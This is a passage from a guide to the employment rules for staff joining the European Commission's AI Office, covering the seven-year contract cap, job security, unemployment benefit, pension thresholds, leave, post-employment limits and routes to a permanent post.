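A separate Commission rule normally prevents a contract agent nearing the six-year limit from spending another six years in a temporary post. People can spend no more than seven years in any twelve on non-permanent contracts at the Commission, according to U4U's *The anti cumulation rule* (2019), a set of training slides from a staff union. The Commission counts the twelve years back from the end of the proposed new contract.

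The table shows two ways a lawyer who joins the AI Office on a 3b contract in March 2027 could use her seven years.

| Date | Stays on 3b contracts | Moves to a temporary post after three years |
|---|---|---|
| March 2027 | Starts as a contract agent | Starts as a contract agent |
| March 2030 | Renews for three years | Starts a three-year temporary contract |
| March 2033 | Reaches the 3b limit; could take a temporary contract of just under a year | Could extend by just under a year |
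| Early 2034 | Reaches the seven-year cap | Reaches the seven-year cap |

Both paths end at the same time, but on the second she spends almost four years on the administrators' pay scale rather than at most one. She would then have to work elsewhere for about five years before the Commission could give her another temporary contract. U4U counts a year as 220 days and warns that the total must stay below 1,540 days, so the last contract has to be slightly shorter than a year. Part-time days count as full days.

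Time at other EU institutions and agencies does not count towards the cap. Time as a seconded national expert (a national civil servant on loan to the Commission) has not counted since 2019 either, according to the EU food safety agency EFSA's *Decision on the non-application of the Commission Decision on the maximum duration* (2019). The cap does not apply to 2(f) agents, or generally to 3a agents, so an agency job remains possible after six or seven years at the AI Office.

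The Commission can make exceptions in the interest of the service. It is unclear how often it does so, and a candidate should not plan around one.

### Job security

All three kinds of staff serve nine months' probation, which illness or maternity leave can extend to at most 15 months. Contract and temporary agents whom the Commission dismisses at that stage get a third of a month's basic salary for each month of probation completed. After nine months, that comes to three months' pay, compared with two for an official.

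From then on, officials are far more secure. For other staff, the main risk is that their contract runs out, because a fixed-term contract ends on its last day without notice unless the department renews it. The Commission can also end a contract early. It must then give one month's notice per year of service, up to three months, or up to six after a renewal, and pay a third of basic salary for the time left on the contract. An agent with 18 months to go would therefore receive six months' basic salary. The CEOS does not list acceptable reasons for ending a contract with notice, and it allows the Commission to dismiss an agent who is still too ill to work when paid sick leave runs out.

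The Staff Regulations list the grounds for ending an official's employment. Apart from retirement and resignation, the main ones are serious misconduct and incompetence. Dismissal for incompetence takes years. An official with three unsatisfactory annual reports in a row, and no sign of progress, drops one grade. The institution dismisses them only if the next two reports are also unsatisfactory. If an institution cuts posts, officials who lose theirs receive an allowance and have priority for suitable vacancies for two years.

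### Unemployment benefit

Former contract and temporary agents can claim an EU unemployment allowance if they did not resign, worked for at least six months, live in an EU country and register there as jobseekers. The allowance is 60% of final basic salary in the first year, 45% in the second and 30% in the third, but it lasts for at most a third of the time worked. Someone can therefore claim for at most four months after a one-year contract, or two years after a six-year contract.

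After the first six months, the allowance also has a ceiling, €2,837 a month for contract agents and €3,783 for temporary agents. A contract agent who leaves after six years on €5,139 a month would receive, before tax:

- about €3,083 a month for the first six months;
- €2,837 a month for the next six;
- about €2,312 a month in the second year.

The EU deducts any national unemployment benefit from these amounts. Recipients keep their EU health insurance without paying contributions.

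### Pension rights

Staff who leave before 66 need ten years' service to earn an EU pension. Each year of service adds 1.8% of final basic salary to the pension, so ten years give 18%. A six-year contract on its own is too short to qualify, and so is an unbroken series of temporary and 3b contracts at the Commission, which is capped at seven years.

Depending on the case, a person who leaves too early for a pension can transfer the value of their pension rights to another scheme or receive a severance grant. U4U says the money is usually paid as a lump sum into a national pension fund, and advises people with several separate periods of EU service to keep their payslips.

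Contract service also counts toward the ten-year threshold if the person later becomes an official or a temporary agent. For example, six years in the AI Office followed directly by four as an official, or as a 2(f) agent at an agency, would reach it.

### Moving and taking leave

Officials can apply for transfers within the Commission or to other institutions. They can also go on secondment to another institution and ask to stay there after six months. The Commission can move officials where it needs them, so someone who joins to work on AI may later have to work on something else.

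Contract agents can change departments too. The European Commission amends their existing contract, and the move doesn't restart the six-year limit. After three years, they may also apply for some 3a posts that the Commission advertises internally, but departments consider them only if they find no suitable 3a candidate. Those who are selected serve a new probation period and have a chance of an indefinite contract, usually in a different kind of workplace, such as a Commission representation in a national capital.

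2(f) staff can move between agencies fairly easily. They keep their grade and step if they go straight from one agency to another and the new vacancy covers that grade.

Unpaid leave may matter more to people who want to try a job outside government. Officials can ask for a year at a time, up to 12 years over a career. The Commission grants this leave in exceptional circumstances and can fill the post in the meantime. When the leave ends, it must offer the official the first suitable vacancy in their grade. Officials on leave need permission for any outside work, and cannot get it for lobbying the Commission if this could create a conflict of interest. Contract and temporary agents at the Commission can generally take only about three months of unpaid leave in their first four years, and up to a year after that.

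### Working for an AI company or advocacy group afterwards

Under Article 16 of the Staff Regulations, former officials, temporary agents and contract agents must all tell the Commission before they take any job, paid or unpaid, within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. If the Commission doesn't respond within 30 working days, the job counts as approved.

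Someone who moves from the AI safety unit to a company whose models she evaluated should expect questions, and possibly a ban on working on certain files. A job at an advocacy group could raise similar concerns if it involves the same cases. Former senior officials also face, in principle, a 12-month ban on lobbying their old colleagues about matters they handled.

If a former staff member invents something related to the EU's work within a year of leaving, the EU owns it unless the inventor can show that it did not come from the job. Staff also may not hold a financial interest in a company under the Commission's authority if that interest could impair their independence, so a recruit who owns shares in an AI company should raise this before signing a contract.

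### Ways to a permanent post

Contract and temporary agents can enter open competitions, including the 2026 AD5 competition, on the same terms as everyone else. They can also enter internal competitions, which have far fewer candidates and places.

The most relevant recent example is COM/AD5/108/2026, a general competition for administrators with 100 places. Applications closed on 30 June 2026. It was open to temporary agents in the AD grades, assistants from grade AST3 upwards and FG IV contract agents, according to EU Training (2026). Contract agents needed 36 months' service. The stages were:

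1. A reasoning test of 24 questions in 36 minutes. Candidates had to reach the 60th percentile of a comparison group, which only about four in ten of that group would do.
2. A test of EU knowledge, with 30 questions and a pass mark of 15.
3. A written test, such as a briefing based on a set of documents. The selection board marks it only for the 250 candidates with the best EU knowledge scores.
4. A check of qualifications, which continues down the ranking until 150 people qualify.
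5. An oral test of up to an hour, with a presentation and an interview.

The best 100 go on the reserve list. Candidates here face an interview, which the open AD5 competition does not have, so experience of Commission work should help them more. The number of applicants does not appear to be public, so the odds can't be compared. The eligible group is probably large, since contract agents of all kinds made up about a fifth of the Commission's staff in 2015.

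The service requirement excluded almost all of the AI Office's contract recruits. The Office published its first calls in March 2024, so nobody hired through them could have had 36 months' service by June 2026 unless they had already worked elsewhere in the Commission. Someone who starts in March 2027 would become eligible in March 2030 and reach the six-year limit in March 2033. The Commission has no obligation to hold a suitable competition in those three years.

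Under the Staff Regulations, institutions may open internal competitions to contract agents only in exceptional cases. Article 82(7) of the CEOS requires three years' service and lets FG IV agents compete for administrator posts only at grades AD5 and AD6. It also caps contract agents appointed through internal competitions at 5% of appointments each year. If the institutions appointed 1,000 administrators in a year, no more than 50 could be contract agents who came through this route. A contract agent can therefore pass an internal competition and still have to wait for a post. The cap does not appear to apply to contract agents who pass an open competition.

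Temporary agents have better access to internal competitions than contract agents. The CEOS sets no three-year wait for them, though a competition notice can require some service, and they can enter at higher grades. In 2026, for example, the Commission ran an internal AD7 competition that contract agents could not legally enter. Someone at AD7 who becomes an official through an AD5 competition drops to AD5 pay, so temporary agents should check the grade before they apply.

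### Could the rules change?

The Contract and Temporary Staff Collective's *Call for signatures* asks the Commission to let people work for up to six years as a contract agent and another six as a temporary agent, which would take them past the ten years needed for a pension. It also asks for reform of the seven-year cap, and for internal competitions to be held four times every six years for contract staff and once a year for temporary staff.

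The Collective argues that none of this requires a change to the Staff Regulations. That seems right for the seven-year cap, which is the Commission's own rule. The claim is more doubtful for the competitions, because four in six years would be hard to describe as exceptional. Even if the Commission held them, the 5% cap would still limit how many contract agents it could appoint, and only EU legislation can change that cap.

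The Collective addressed its demands to a group advising on the future of the Commission's civil service. Catherine Day, a former secretary-general of the Commission, chairs the group (Agence Europe, *Catherine Day to chair think tank on future of civil service*, 2025). It published its final report, with nine recommendations, on 26 October 2026. The report feeds into a wider review of how the Commission works, led by Piotr Serafin, the commissioner for budget and public administration. The Commission has promised the review's final recommendations by the end of 2026 and had not published them by 20 November.

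A rewrite of the Staff Regulations themselves looks less likely in the short term. It was not on the agenda in January, according to GRASPE (2026), the journal of a reflection group on the European civil service, though the group feared that budget cuts could eventually lead to a rewrite. Candidates who start in 2027 should assume that the six-year and seven-year limits will apply to them.
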